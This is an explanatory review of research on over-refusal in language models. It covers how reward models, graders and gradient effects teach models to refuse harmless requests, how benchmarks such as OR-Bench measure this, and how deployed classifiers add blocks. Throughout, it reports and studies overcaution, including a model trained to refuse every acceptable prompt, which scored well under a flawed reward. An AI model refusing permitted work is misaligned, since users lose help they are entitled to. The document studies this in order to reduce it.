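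The model trained on human data seems to have had most trouble with real users' requests. Up to 198 of the 283 acceptable prompts came from XSTest, the set of safe but alarming questions by Röttger and colleagues, and the remaining 85 or so came from WildChat. In a separate automatic test, the model refused only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts, or about 9. It refused about 43 acceptable prompts in the human evaluation, so around 34 of those must have been WildChat prompts, a refusal rate of roughly 40%. This estimate is rough because it combines automatic and human judgments, but it suggests that testing on XSTest alone would have made over-refusal look much less common.

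Mu and colleagues also added the rules to the reward model trained on human ratings. In a smaller assistant, this cut over-refusals by 16% compared with using that reward model alone. So a direct penalty for needless refusals can partly offset a cautious reward model without new ratings.

### The model that refused everything

The 84.70% figure comes from a second attempt. The first model trained on the human safety data refused every acceptable prompt in the test set and scored perfectly on safety.

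Mu and colleagues traced the over-refusal to the responses that annotators had collected. The instructions asked for varied responses but did not say how many acceptable prompts should include an example of a needless refusal, and only a third did. The safety data had as many prompts the model should refuse as prompts it should answer, so the reward model was trained on about three good refusals for every bad one. This was enough to cause over-refusal even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons.

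The number of bad refusals may be low because most responses came from a model trained only to be helpful, not because annotators liked refusals. Such a model would rarely refuse an acceptable prompt unless specifically asked to. If it made four attempts at the Python question, an annotator could score them all correctly without showing the reward model that refusing would be worse.

On acceptable prompts, the faulty reward model scored refusals almost the same as helpful answers. A refusal was also the right response to half of the safety prompts, so a policy that refused everything could score well on both halves. The similar scores for refusals and helpful answers resemble the lander's tie between landing and hovering, where the takeover signal does not favour landing, though this comparison is an inference.

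To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each acceptable prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. They did not replace the annotators or ask them to be less cautious. On the automatic version of the test, the share of acceptable prompts that the model did not refuse rose from zero to 84.40%, compared with 97.84% for the model trained only on helpfulness.

Missing data therefore explains most of the original failure. After the fix, a gap of about 13 percentage points remained. Rater caution could explain at most that gap, which could also have other causes.

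The annotators classed 2,679 of the 5,871 training prompts as acceptable, while the automatic system used to label prompts for the rules classed 2,855 that way. This is weak evidence that the annotators were more cautious, since the difference is only 3% of the prompts. Without a trusted third judgment, it also isn't clear which was right.

The remaining gap may also reflect too little data. When Mu and colleagues trained on only 518 human-rated responses, the model did slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal, though a different group of annotators had rated those responses. In the runs that used rules, a higher proportion of prompts the model should refuse made it safer but increased over-refusal. Removing the helpfulness score from the safety prompts also increased over-refusal slightly. These runs all used the same rules, so a change in anyone's attitude to risk can't explain the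 differences.

### When the labels come from a model

Automatic graders make mistakes too. Mu and colleagues trained otherwise identical assistants with graders of four sizes. Each ranking error below is how often the combined reward was higher for a worse response than for the ideal one.

| Grader (training compute relative to the largest) | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors on prompts to answer | Ranking errors on prompts to refuse firmly |
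|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small (0.001%) | 43.8% | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small (0.1%) | 68.1% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium (0.5%) | 74.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large (100%) | 93.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Assistants trained with larger graders refused fewer acceptable requests, while their safety stayed about the same. In the table, small graders made most of their mistakes on requests that the assistant should have answered, which may explain the difference. Mu and colleagues concluded that small graders mainly encouraged refusal.

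This is good evidence that an inaccurate automatic judge can cause over-refusal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false positives, in which the judge marks a harmless response as unsafe, because the graders also misjudged apologies, tone and helpfulness. Larger graders weren't better at every judgment. The small grader correctly judged whether a response was a refusal 94% of the time, and the medium one only 29%. The fitted weights can partly compensate for such errors, since a judgment that is usually wrong is still useful with its sign reversed.

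*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared models trained on a judge's safety labels with models trained on labels shared across each prompt. The models trained on the judge's labels refused 45.58% of harmless prompts, while those trained on shared labels refused 40.47%. Repeated training runs varied by only about 0.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both refused toxic prompts at almost the same rate, 84.76% with the judge's labels and 85.01% with shared labels.

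Training with the judge's labels led to more refusals with no detectable gain in safety. But the comparison doesn't show that false positives caused the extra refusals, because the two kinds of label may differ in other ways. The models that refused less may not have given more useful answers, since more of their responses to harmless prompts reached the 200-token length limit (70.63% compared with 66.13%).

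Separate tests of safety classifiers show how common false positives can be. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a classifier that wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak test set and missed 3.30% of the harmful ones. In the human evaluation by Mu and colleagues, the moderation model had flagged about 155 WildChat prompts, and the researchers judged at least 85 of them acceptable. The model may have been deliberately set to flag broadly, because it was used to find test material.

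Nobody used these false positives to train an assistant, so their effect has to be inferred. In the earlier worked example, random false flags on 10% of answers cut the answer rate from 80% to about 60% or 3%, depending on the weight *w*. A real classifier is more likely to flag the same questions every time. If it always flags the answers to 9% of harmless questions, the assistant learns to refuse nearly all of those and still answers 80% of the rest. Its overall answer rate is then about 73% at either value of *w*. Consistent mistakes would lower the answer rate less than random ones, provided that the refusals didn't spread to similar questions.

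Better human labels would not necessarily make a classifier less cautious. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the classifier with the 9.05% error rate. They agreed with the original labels on 72.5% of prompts. Labels changed from harmful to safe on 12.3% and from safe to harmful on 15.2%, so the human labels were slightly more cautious overall.

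### How correct refusals spread

Research from 2026 offers several explanations for how a model can learn to refuse harmless requests even when every label in its training data is correct.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, use the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. The model should refuse because the testimonial is fake, but training links refusal to the whole request, including harmless phrases such as "create a video" and "can you help me". They call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

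In a test of this idea, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each training request and kept the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.63% of these harmless requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all the harmless ones.

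In another run, the researchers mixed in answers to ordinary requests, and the model refused 71% of the triggers. When they reworded the triggers to be less like the originals, the rate fell in steps to 45%. This fits the idea that refusals spread by similarity.

The obvious remedy is to add examples of helpful answers, but its effect depends on what those examples contain. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers.

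| Result for Llama 3 | Before safety training | With general instructions | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused school maths problems | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Refused database questions | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused hard questions from OR-Bench | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Failed to refuse harmful requests from SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

A small number of well-matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than a large number of general ones, though the model also failed to refuse harmful requests more often. This fits the first human-data run by Mu and colleagues, where plentiful helpfulness data did not train the reward model to penalize refusals of acceptable safety-related prompts. The reward model needed examples of such refusals marked as bad.

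No company would release an assistant that refuses almost every school maths problem, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward instead of copying, the model refused no maths problems with either set of examples. It still refused 98% of the hard OR-Bench questions with the general instructions and 57% with the matched ones. They counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently and count some helpful answers as refusals.

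Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training updates. For each example, training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers for adjusting the model to make the target response more likely. Gradients from harmful requests were very similar to one another, so their effects added up. They also resembled the gradients that would teach the model to refuse harmless but alarming questions.

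Let *m* be the log probability of refusing one of these questions minus the log probability of answering it helpfully. One small update on harmful requests changes *m* by about

η · (g_refuse · g_harmful − g_answer · g_harmful).

Here η is the size of the update, and each product measures how far two gradients point in the same direction. If, for illustration, the product with the harmful-request gradient is 0.5 for refusing the harmless question and 0.2 for answering it, an update of size 0.1 raises *m* by 0.03. Each change is tiny, but repeated changes during training push the model towards refusing the question, even if no training example shows a refusal of it.

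Chen and colleagues tested this with 500 training examples, each paired with a suitable response: 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones, and 100 borderline ones, which are harmless but which models tend to refuse. When the model trains on the borderline requests, their method removes the part of each update that lies along the main refusal directions. It also trains the model to keep harmful and borderline requests apart in its internal representations.

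Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters originally complied with 26% of hard OR-Bench questions. Ordinary training on the 500 examples raised this to 66%, the removal step alone raised it to 72%, and the full method raised it to 77%. Most of the improvement thus came from including suitable examples. Gradient coupling seems to explain a smaller part of the problem, at least for this model.

For Google's Gemma 7B, ordinary training on the same examples reduced compliance from 62% to 58%, even though the labels were correct. The full method raised it to 70%. This is the clearer case for the gradient explanation, but it comes from one small, old model on one test. On three of the other four tests of over-refusal, ordinary training made Gemma more willing to answer.

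*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to the original training on text, before any safety training. It argues that a base model learns to treat toxic requests and requests that only look toxic as similar, so what the model later learns about one carries over to the other. A round of training designed to separate them reduced over-refusal. If this explanation is right, the prior policy can contribute to over-refusal without having refused anything itself.

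The wording of refusals may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* separates a refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and the reason for refusing. Training on the reasons alone led to fewer refusals of harmless questions, with comparable safety. The stock statement seems to encourage a model to react to words like "shoot" without considering what the user means, whereas a reason for refusing to explain how to shoot a person doesn't apply to shooting a photograph. Chen and colleagues also suggest that repetitive refusals make the gradients from harmful requests more alike, which would help to explain the result.

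These experiments support a learning explanation, because the researchers could produce or reduce over-refusal without any change in human caution. They don't rule out that raters' caution contributed to over-refusal in commercial systems, whose training data are usually private.

### How much the raters explain

*Constitutional AI* offers the strongest evidence that over-refusal comes from raters, because it reports that workers rewarded evasive answers. The hotline example shows that annotators' own assumptions can enter the data, though it concerns what they found helpful more than how much risk they would accept. The small difference between human and automatic labels in the OpenAI experiment is weaker evidence.

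Under the threshold model, even a calm rater may reward evasiveness by picking the refusal when asked only which response is less harmful. *Constitutional AI* addresses this by changing the instructions to raters, not their attitude to risk, but the new instructions apply only when both responses are equally harmless.

Disagreement between raters is also poor evidence of different attitudes to risk. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked at cases where AI annotators gave conflicting safety labels. Some annotators had judged the user's prompt when the task was to judge the response. In other cases, the policy didn't cover the kind of response being judged, such as one that refuses to answer but explains how to search for the answer. Only some of the conflicts reflected different values, for example about sexual content.

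These causes would affect training differently. If an annotator marks every response to a dangerous question as unsafe, refusals and answers get the same rating, so the mistake doesn't train the model to refuse. Marking only the answers as unsafe does train it to refuse.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that raters may share the same values but understand "harmless" differently, or rely on superficial features when short of time. It recommends letting raters say they are unsure, since a forced choice may not reflect a real preference.

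Errors in safety data can also push a model towards answering. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to check PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that labels the safer of two responses. GPT-4o mini judged the preferred response unsafe in 82.2% of the pairs. Even a very cautious rater who must choose between two harmful answers will teach the model to prefer one of them.

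## Caution measured in released models and deployed vehicles

The training data of most commercial systems are private, so outsiders usually have to judge a system's caution from the finished product. For a language model, the basic measure is

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / harmless prompts tried.

Someone has to decide which prompts are harmless and which responses count as refusals, and both decisions can move the result a long way.

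### How OR-Bench finds its prompts

Random samples of ordinary prompts produce very few refusals, so Cui and colleagues built a test from prompts likely to cause them. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of 10 categories, such as violence and privacy. After they removed duplicates, the same model rewrote each request as five milder prompts meant to be harmless but still set off a refusal. For example, a request about killing a person became one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three AI moderators then voted on the prompts, and about 80,000 went into the test.

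Claude 2.1 refused 73% of these prompts and an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49%, but newer models refused far fewer. Cui and colleagues therefore added a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused. They also included 600 harmful prompts to detect models that score well only because they answer everything.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard subset. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Claude models were the safest and over-refused the most, while Mistral models accepted most prompts.

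This result describes 32 models from 2023 and 2024, such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o. They came from only eight families, and models in the same family probably share training methods, so they amount to fewer than 32 independent examples. The correlation also depends on the hard subset containing only harmless prompts.

### Who decides that a prompt is harmless

In *ORFUZZ*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a random 10% of OR-Bench's hard subset, along with samples from other tests, and collected responses from five small open models. For each response, 20 volunteers judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the model had refused, and whether the response was harmful. According to the paper's August 2025 version, they judged about 51% of the sampled OR-Bench prompts harmful.

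The figure covers only the hard subset of the 80,000 prompts. The volunteers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.552, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About a third of the sampled OR-Bench prompts had harm scores between 40% and 60%, counting each "not sure" as half a vote, so lowering the cutoff for "harmful" from 60% to 40% would change their labels. The volunteers were nearly unanimous that a question about expressing controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection" was harmful, but they split evenly on a similar test prompt about making a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop.

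The way Cui and colleagues chose the hard subset may explain much of the disagreement. Their moderators passed 96% of the prompts that experts judged safe and 16% of those judged harmful. If 10% of the original prompts are harmful, 1,000 prompts yield 864 safe ones and 16 harmful ones after moderation, so 1.8% of those that pass are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,450 harmful prompts, more than the whole hard subset holds. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones, so selecting refused prompts would also select harmful prompts that the moderators missed. This is an inference from the moderators' error rates. The true number should be lower, because Cui and colleagues put the starting share of harmful prompts below 10%, and any further screening of the subset would reduce the number again.

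The two groups also used different standards. Cui and colleagues counted a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer was possible, and they kept some suspicious-looking prompts because another model had answered them safely. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the prompt itself was harmful. A question that sounds sinister can have a harmless answer, so the same prompt can meet one standard but not the other.

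The measured rate depends heavily on the standard used. The middle column of the table shows roughly the rate a tester would report after accepting every OR-Bench label. The last column counts a refusal only if most volunteers also judged the prompt harmless.

| Model | Average share of volunteers who saw a refusal | Over-refusals by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 76% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 13% |
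| Phi-3.5 mini | 41% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 18% | 0.7% |

The order of the models hardly changes, but every rate falls by more than half. Zhang and colleagues also divide by all the sampled prompts, including the harmful ones. Dividing only by the prompts the volunteers judged harmless would roughly double the rates in the last column, to about 65% for Gemma.

The disputed labels also affect the 0.89 correlation. If the volunteers are right about half of the hard subset, a model that refused exactly those prompts and answered the rest would make no mistakes, yet OR-Bench would give it an over-refusal rate of about 50%. Careful models would then look over-cautious partly because of the labels. The correlation may still reflect a real trade-off, but its size is hard to interpret.

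The volunteers had their own threshold for calling a prompt harmful, so their majority vote can't be treated as the correct answer either. Cui and colleagues had tried using human workers as moderators and found them less accurate than the AI models, because many prompts required specialist knowledge. A volunteer who doesn't know what a chemical is used for may well err towards calling a question about it harmful.

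People agreed more about simpler prompts. The safe questions in XSTest had an average harm score of 17%, compared with 53% for the hard subset of OR-Bench. None of the five models over-refused the question about killing a Python process. Three of them did not over-refuse any question in the XSTest sample, so XSTest no longer distinguishes between such models.

Zhang and colleagues responded by building a program that searches for harmless prompts that a given model refuses. A judge trained on the volunteers' answers checks each result. On average, 6.98% of the program's attempts produced a valid over-refusal, and the 1,855 best prompts drew over-refusals 63.56% of the time across ten models. These figures measure how well the search works, not how often people meet a refusal in ordinary use.

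### When a refusal contains an answer

Testers who agree on the prompts still need a way to recognise refusals. Searching responses for phrases such as "I cannot" takes little compute, and Cui and colleagues did this for the full set of 80,000 prompts. On samples from two models, the results differed from GPT-4's judgments by only 2.4% and 1.2%.

Automatic judges do much worse on hedged answers. In the 2026 revision of *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues asked 26 models 864 survey questions about values, often telling them to answer as a person from a particular country in the Middle East or North Africa. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, helped decide which responses were refusals. Three people then read 500 responses it had labelled as refusals. By majority vote, 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer, and the readers agreed almost perfectly.

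Typically, a response contained a disclaimer that the model had no survey data or couldn't offer personal opinions, followed by a number. In other cases, the model replied as an AI assistant despite the instruction to answer as a resident of the country, but still chose a value. A label that allows only "refused" or "answered" doesn't describe these responses well.

Zahraei and colleagues used a set of rules to screen 218,901 responses labelled as refusals, because there were too many for people to read. The rules flagged 36.5% of them as probably not refusals. Among the 500 responses that people had read, the readers confirmed 89% of the flags and did not dispute any response that the rules called a clear refusal.

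The rules had flagged only 27.6% of the 500. A simple random sample of that size would very rarely fall so far below 36.5%, so the responses that people read may have been easier than the rest. The check also covered only responses labelled as refusals, so it can't show how many real refusals the judge missed.

These labeling mistakes matter more for individual models than for the average. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often models refused sensitive questions than benign ones. Correcting the labels reduced the average gap from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. But the gap fell from 20.5 points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic-language model that tends to give long, rambling answers, so anyone ranking models by the original labels would have mistaken its wordiness for caution.

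### What developers reported in 2026

Developers' system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, are more current than OR-Bench. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on sensitive topics such as user wellbeing. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among its recent models and a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests.

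Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares safety on harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones in a chart. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both respects and added fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats. A test that counts only refusals would miss such caveats, which are also a form of caution.

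As with radiologists, differences between one model and the next can reflect preference or skill. If a model becomes readier to refuse, it will refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, as Sonnet 5 did in the coding tests. If it gets better at telling the two apart, it can improve on both, as OpenAI reports for Astra. The correlation in OR-Bench therefore doesn't mean that a given gain in safety always brings the same loss of helpfulness. A model may also change in both ways at once, and two scores aren't enough to separate the effects.

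These are the developers' assessments on their own tests, and they can't be combined into a single ranking. OpenAI built its safety tests around difficult conversations in which earlier models had done badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Each company also decides which requests count as legitimate, so a model that perfectly follows an overly cautious policy will show no over-refusal.

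### Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier

OpenAI ran Astra's main safety tests without the safeguards that surround the deployed model. That is the right way to study what the model learned, but customers may encounter more caution than the tests show.

Anthropic's September release makes it unusually easy to separate caution imposed by safeguards from caution learned in training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, with identical weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity than Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly. If Fable 5.1 blocks a request that Mythos 5.1 answers under the same conditions, the extra caution comes from the safeguards.

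The cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything related to hacking to a separate language model. The two together decide whether to block the conversation. If they block it, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable on most interfaces. A benchmark that only counted refusals would presumably record this as an answer, even though the user didn't get the model they asked for.

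Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it works on the classifiers, which it expects to block some benign and borderline uses. In Anthropic's tests on defensive coding, classifiers blocked fewer sessions with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, but more than with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier isn't intended to block. The classifiers are intended to stop people from searching compiled programs for security flaws, because attackers use this technique more than defenders do. Blocking people who do this for innocent reasons is a drawback of the policy, but it isn't a false positive under this definition.

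The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes correct blocks, so the headline misleadingly suggests that it measures how often people are blocked for saying hello.

Most blocks can be wrong even when the trigger rate is low. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions, that 1% of sessions are harmful, and that the safeguards catch all of the harmful ones. Three-quarters of the blocks then fall on harmless sessions, though only about 3% of harmless sessions are affected. This pattern is common when real misuse is rare.

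Some caution depends on both the model's training and the system around it. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also set stricter limits on some topics for users it believes are under 18. The model learned both the ordinary and the stricter behaviour, but the surrounding system selects which one applies. A tester with an ordinary adult account would see only the ordinary behaviour.

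### Why a vehicle might hesitate

The driving results described earlier came from simulators, a small racing car and a full-size car facing simulated obstacles. None of these experiments measured how often vehicles in public service hesitate needlessly, so applying the results to public roads is an inference.

Measuring hesitation would raise the same difficulty as labelling a prompt. A tester can record how long a car waits at a junction, but also has to judge whether an earlier gap was safe enough to take. Comparing the car with human drivers doesn't settle this, because some drivers take unsafe gaps.

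Takeovers by a safety driver need similar care. Suppose a company replays 100 takeovers in a simulator and finds that the car would have crashed in only three. The other 97 aren't necessarily a sign of nervousness. If the rule p · k · H > c justifies stepping in whenever the risk exceeds 1%, then the driver is right to step in at a risk of 3%. Most justified precautions turn out to have been unnecessary, just as most people whose requests carry a small risk of serious misuse mean no harm.

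A car could also hesitate because its estimates are uncertain, even if it has learned nothing from takeovers. Suppose it needs five seconds to turn left across traffic and estimates that the next gap will last six. If the estimate has a standard deviation of half a second and the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 2.3% chance that the gap is too short. A car that accepts at most a 1% chance of this will wait. If better sensors cut the standard deviation to a quarter of a second, the chance falls to about 0.003%, and the same car will go with its 1% limit unchanged.

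A hand-written rule against entering any gap shorter than seven seconds would produce the same wait, and so might a policy trained on takeovers from a nervous driver. An observer could try to distinguish these causes by varying the conditions. A car with a fixed rule should start accepting gaps at seven seconds in both clear weather and fog, whereas a car whose planner accounts for uncertainty should wait for longer gaps in fog. A learned policy could behave either way, so to tell whether takeovers caused the wait, the company would have to compare versions of the car from before and after training on them.

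A software update that makes a car more assertive wouldn't show whether its earlier caution was learned or came from a rule, either. Liu and colleagues, for instance, added an accelerator rule that made a policy trained on demonstrations less hesitant without retraining it. A developer can offset learned caution with a rule or relax a cautious rule without new data, and passengers would notice the same change.

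### What intermediate versions add

Researchers have a better chance of tracing the cause in language models when developers release versions from several stages of training. Zahraei and colleagues tested such versions of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, with questions about topics that safety training often targets, such as religious tolerance.

| Version of OLMo-3-32B | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy when it answered |
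|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After copying example responses | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After training on preferences | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Accuracy here means closeness to the average survey response in the relevant country, where 1 is an exact match. Refusals almost quadrupled over the last three versions, while the answers the model did give did not become less accurate.

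Refusals increased during preference training, which is consistent with cautious raters being the cause. They rose even more in the final stage, which Zahraei and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Such rewards normally come from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct, so cautious raters aren't an obvious explanation for that increase. Comparing the versions shows when refusals increased, but not which examples or rewards were responsible.

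When a model refused a survey question, Zahraei and colleagues read the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. On sensitive questions, the average prediction from these probabilities scored 0.718 for accuracy, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The difference is small and largely disappeared on a wider set of sensitive questions, but the results still suggest that many refusals withheld an answer the model could have given.

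Outsiders usually have access only to the finished version of a closed system. A high refusal rate could come from cautious raters, a lack of training examples of bad refusals, a classifier, a company policy or the tester's own labels. The controlled comparisons of rating methods described earlier can separate some of these causes because the researchers changed the training themselves.

### When some excess caution is justified

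The size of the possible harm can justify Anthropic's wider margin for Fable 5.1. In the earlier example, refusing a legitimate request cost 1 and the possible harm was 20, so the justified threshold, c / H, was 5%. If the possible harm is an attack on critical infrastructure and H is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%. A request with a 0.1% chance of contributing to such an attack is then worth refusing, even though 999 out of 1,000 people who send it are innocent.

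If a blocked request is passed to Opus 4.8 and that model can do most of what the user wanted, the user loses less, so *c* is smaller and an even lower threshold is justified. A flat refusal doesn't reduce *c* in this way. A margin can also be justified because attackers disguise harmful requests as ordinary ones, and the developer can't be sure the classifier will catch them all.

The argument depends on *H*, which should count only the harm that a refusal would prevent. That harm is small if an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere. Refusing can also cause harm. A programmer who can't get help with a security flaw may leave it open for an attacker to find, which is why Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled programs.

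A similar problem arises with vehicles when stopping isn't safe. Waiting at the side of a quiet road only takes time, so even a small risk of a crash can justify the delay. But stopping in a fast-moving lane may cause the collision it was meant to prevent, so *c* includes a risk of injury and the threshold for stopping should be much higher.

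## Which remedies carry over between robots and language models

A remedy for excess caution that works on a robot arm may rely on something a conversation lacks. Similarly, a wide safety margin can suit a request about hacking but be wrong for a car in a fast-moving lane. In most cases, five differences between the settings determine whether a remedy carries over.

Task success is easier to observe on a robot than in a language model's answer. A supervisor can see whether a peg is in its hole, and a camera with a trained classifier can often detect it, whereas a rater has to guess whether an answer helped the programmer who asked. However, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that a success classifier with up to 95% precision before training can still make many mistakes on a working robot, so they kept correcting its labels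 during training.

Some harms are also easier to reverse than others. A person can pick up a dropped spoon and let the robot try again, but nobody can undo a serious injury or withdraw dangerous instructions that a user has already read.

A robot takes hundreds of small actions, and each one changes what it can do next. Training usually treats a language model's whole response as a single action, although this difference shrinks when the model operates software over many steps.

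Some users of language models hide why they want an answer. A person correcting a robot arm has little reason to mislead it, though someone giving it commands might.

Finally, a supervisor who takes over changes where the robot goes next, so data collected under strict and relaxed supervisors cover different situations. A rater who only reads finished responses doesn't affect what comes next in the conversation, but raters in Anthropic's early harmlessness task did, because each conversation continued from the response they chose.

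### Separate task value from caution

Besides its study of supervisors, *Q-OIL* presents a training method of the same name. The method uses two critics, which are neural networks that estimate how much future reward an action will bring. The task critic learns only from the reward for finishing the task. The optimistic critic also receives a bonus *b* for each action the person takes during a takeover. Training moves their estimates towards these targets:

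task critic: task reward + γ · (task critic's value of the next state)

optimistic critic: task reward + b + γ · (task critic's value of the next state)

The robot's policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, with a small extra push to copy the person's corrections.

Both targets use the task critic for the next state, so only the takeover steps receive the bonus. If the optimistic critic used its own estimate there, the bonus would spread back to the robot's action just before the takeover, which is often the mistake that made the person step in. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point, a takeover lasts 10 steps, and each step earns a bonus of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, a single critic could credit the mistake with up to 4.7 points, so the robot would do better by making the mistake than by finishing the task.

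In simulation, the success rate with two critics stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew. On three tasks with a real arm, the full method had success rates 10–50% higher than other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort. In a two-armed task, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in 50% of tests, compared with 0% for the best alternative. It needed 17 takeovers in training instead of 36.

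These results show that a robot can learn from takeovers without distorting its estimate of task value. They don't show that the separation cures timidity, because Q-OIL's bonus rewards what the person did and never penalises what the robot did beforehand. One inference from Q-OIL is that a developer could put a takeover penalty into the second critic instead. For the lander, the penalty would then apply to a fast descent near the ground without spreading to the earlier approach. But when the danger is real, the penalty often has to spread to earlier actions, since a car must brake before the bend. This version would therefore be better suited to preventing a dropped spoon than a crash.

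Q-OIL's main safeguard has no effect when a language model's whole response counts as one action, because there is no earlier state to which a bonus could spread. The safeguard could matter in long conversations or software tasks, where a correction at the tenth step might otherwise change the value of the first nine.

Language-model developers have separated the two estimates in another way. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, together with a label from the crowdworkers marking each response as safe or unsafe. The assistant then had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. To enforce this, training maximises

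reward − λ · cost,

where the weight λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Once the assistant is safe enough by this standard, training stops pushing it to become safer still. In Anthropic's early work, by contrast, the harmlessness score kept climbing.

After three rounds of this training, Alpaca-7B, a small model, gave harmful responses to 2.5% of the evaluation prompts, down from 53%. Human evaluators also found its answers more helpful. Seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable λ. The main results don't include a refusal rate for harmless questions, so they are only indirect evidence about over-refusal.

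Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the ratings more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset of this kind, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label, so the two judgments carried different information.

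The cost model still contains the raters' threshold, because their safe and unsafe labels determine where its zero lies. The labels push the cost *C* towards a value that satisfies

P(rater labels the response unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C)).

A calm rater would accept the answer about mixing cleaning products, but a cautious one would reject it. If a quarter of the raters are cautious, the labels alone give the answer a cost of about −1.1, which counts as safe. If three-quarters are cautious, the cost rises to about +1.1, which counts as unsafe. Dai and colleagues also instructed raters to label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, which favoured strictness.

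A developer can compensate by moving the limit on average cost, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes as a threshold fixed in advance. That helps if the raters are equally strict about everything and the developer knows how strict they are. It can't correct for raters who are stricter about chemistry than about hacking. Later methods don't solve this problem, because people still have to judge what is harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and proposes balancing reward and cost while the model writes, without retraining it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the split between reward and cost to multimodal models.

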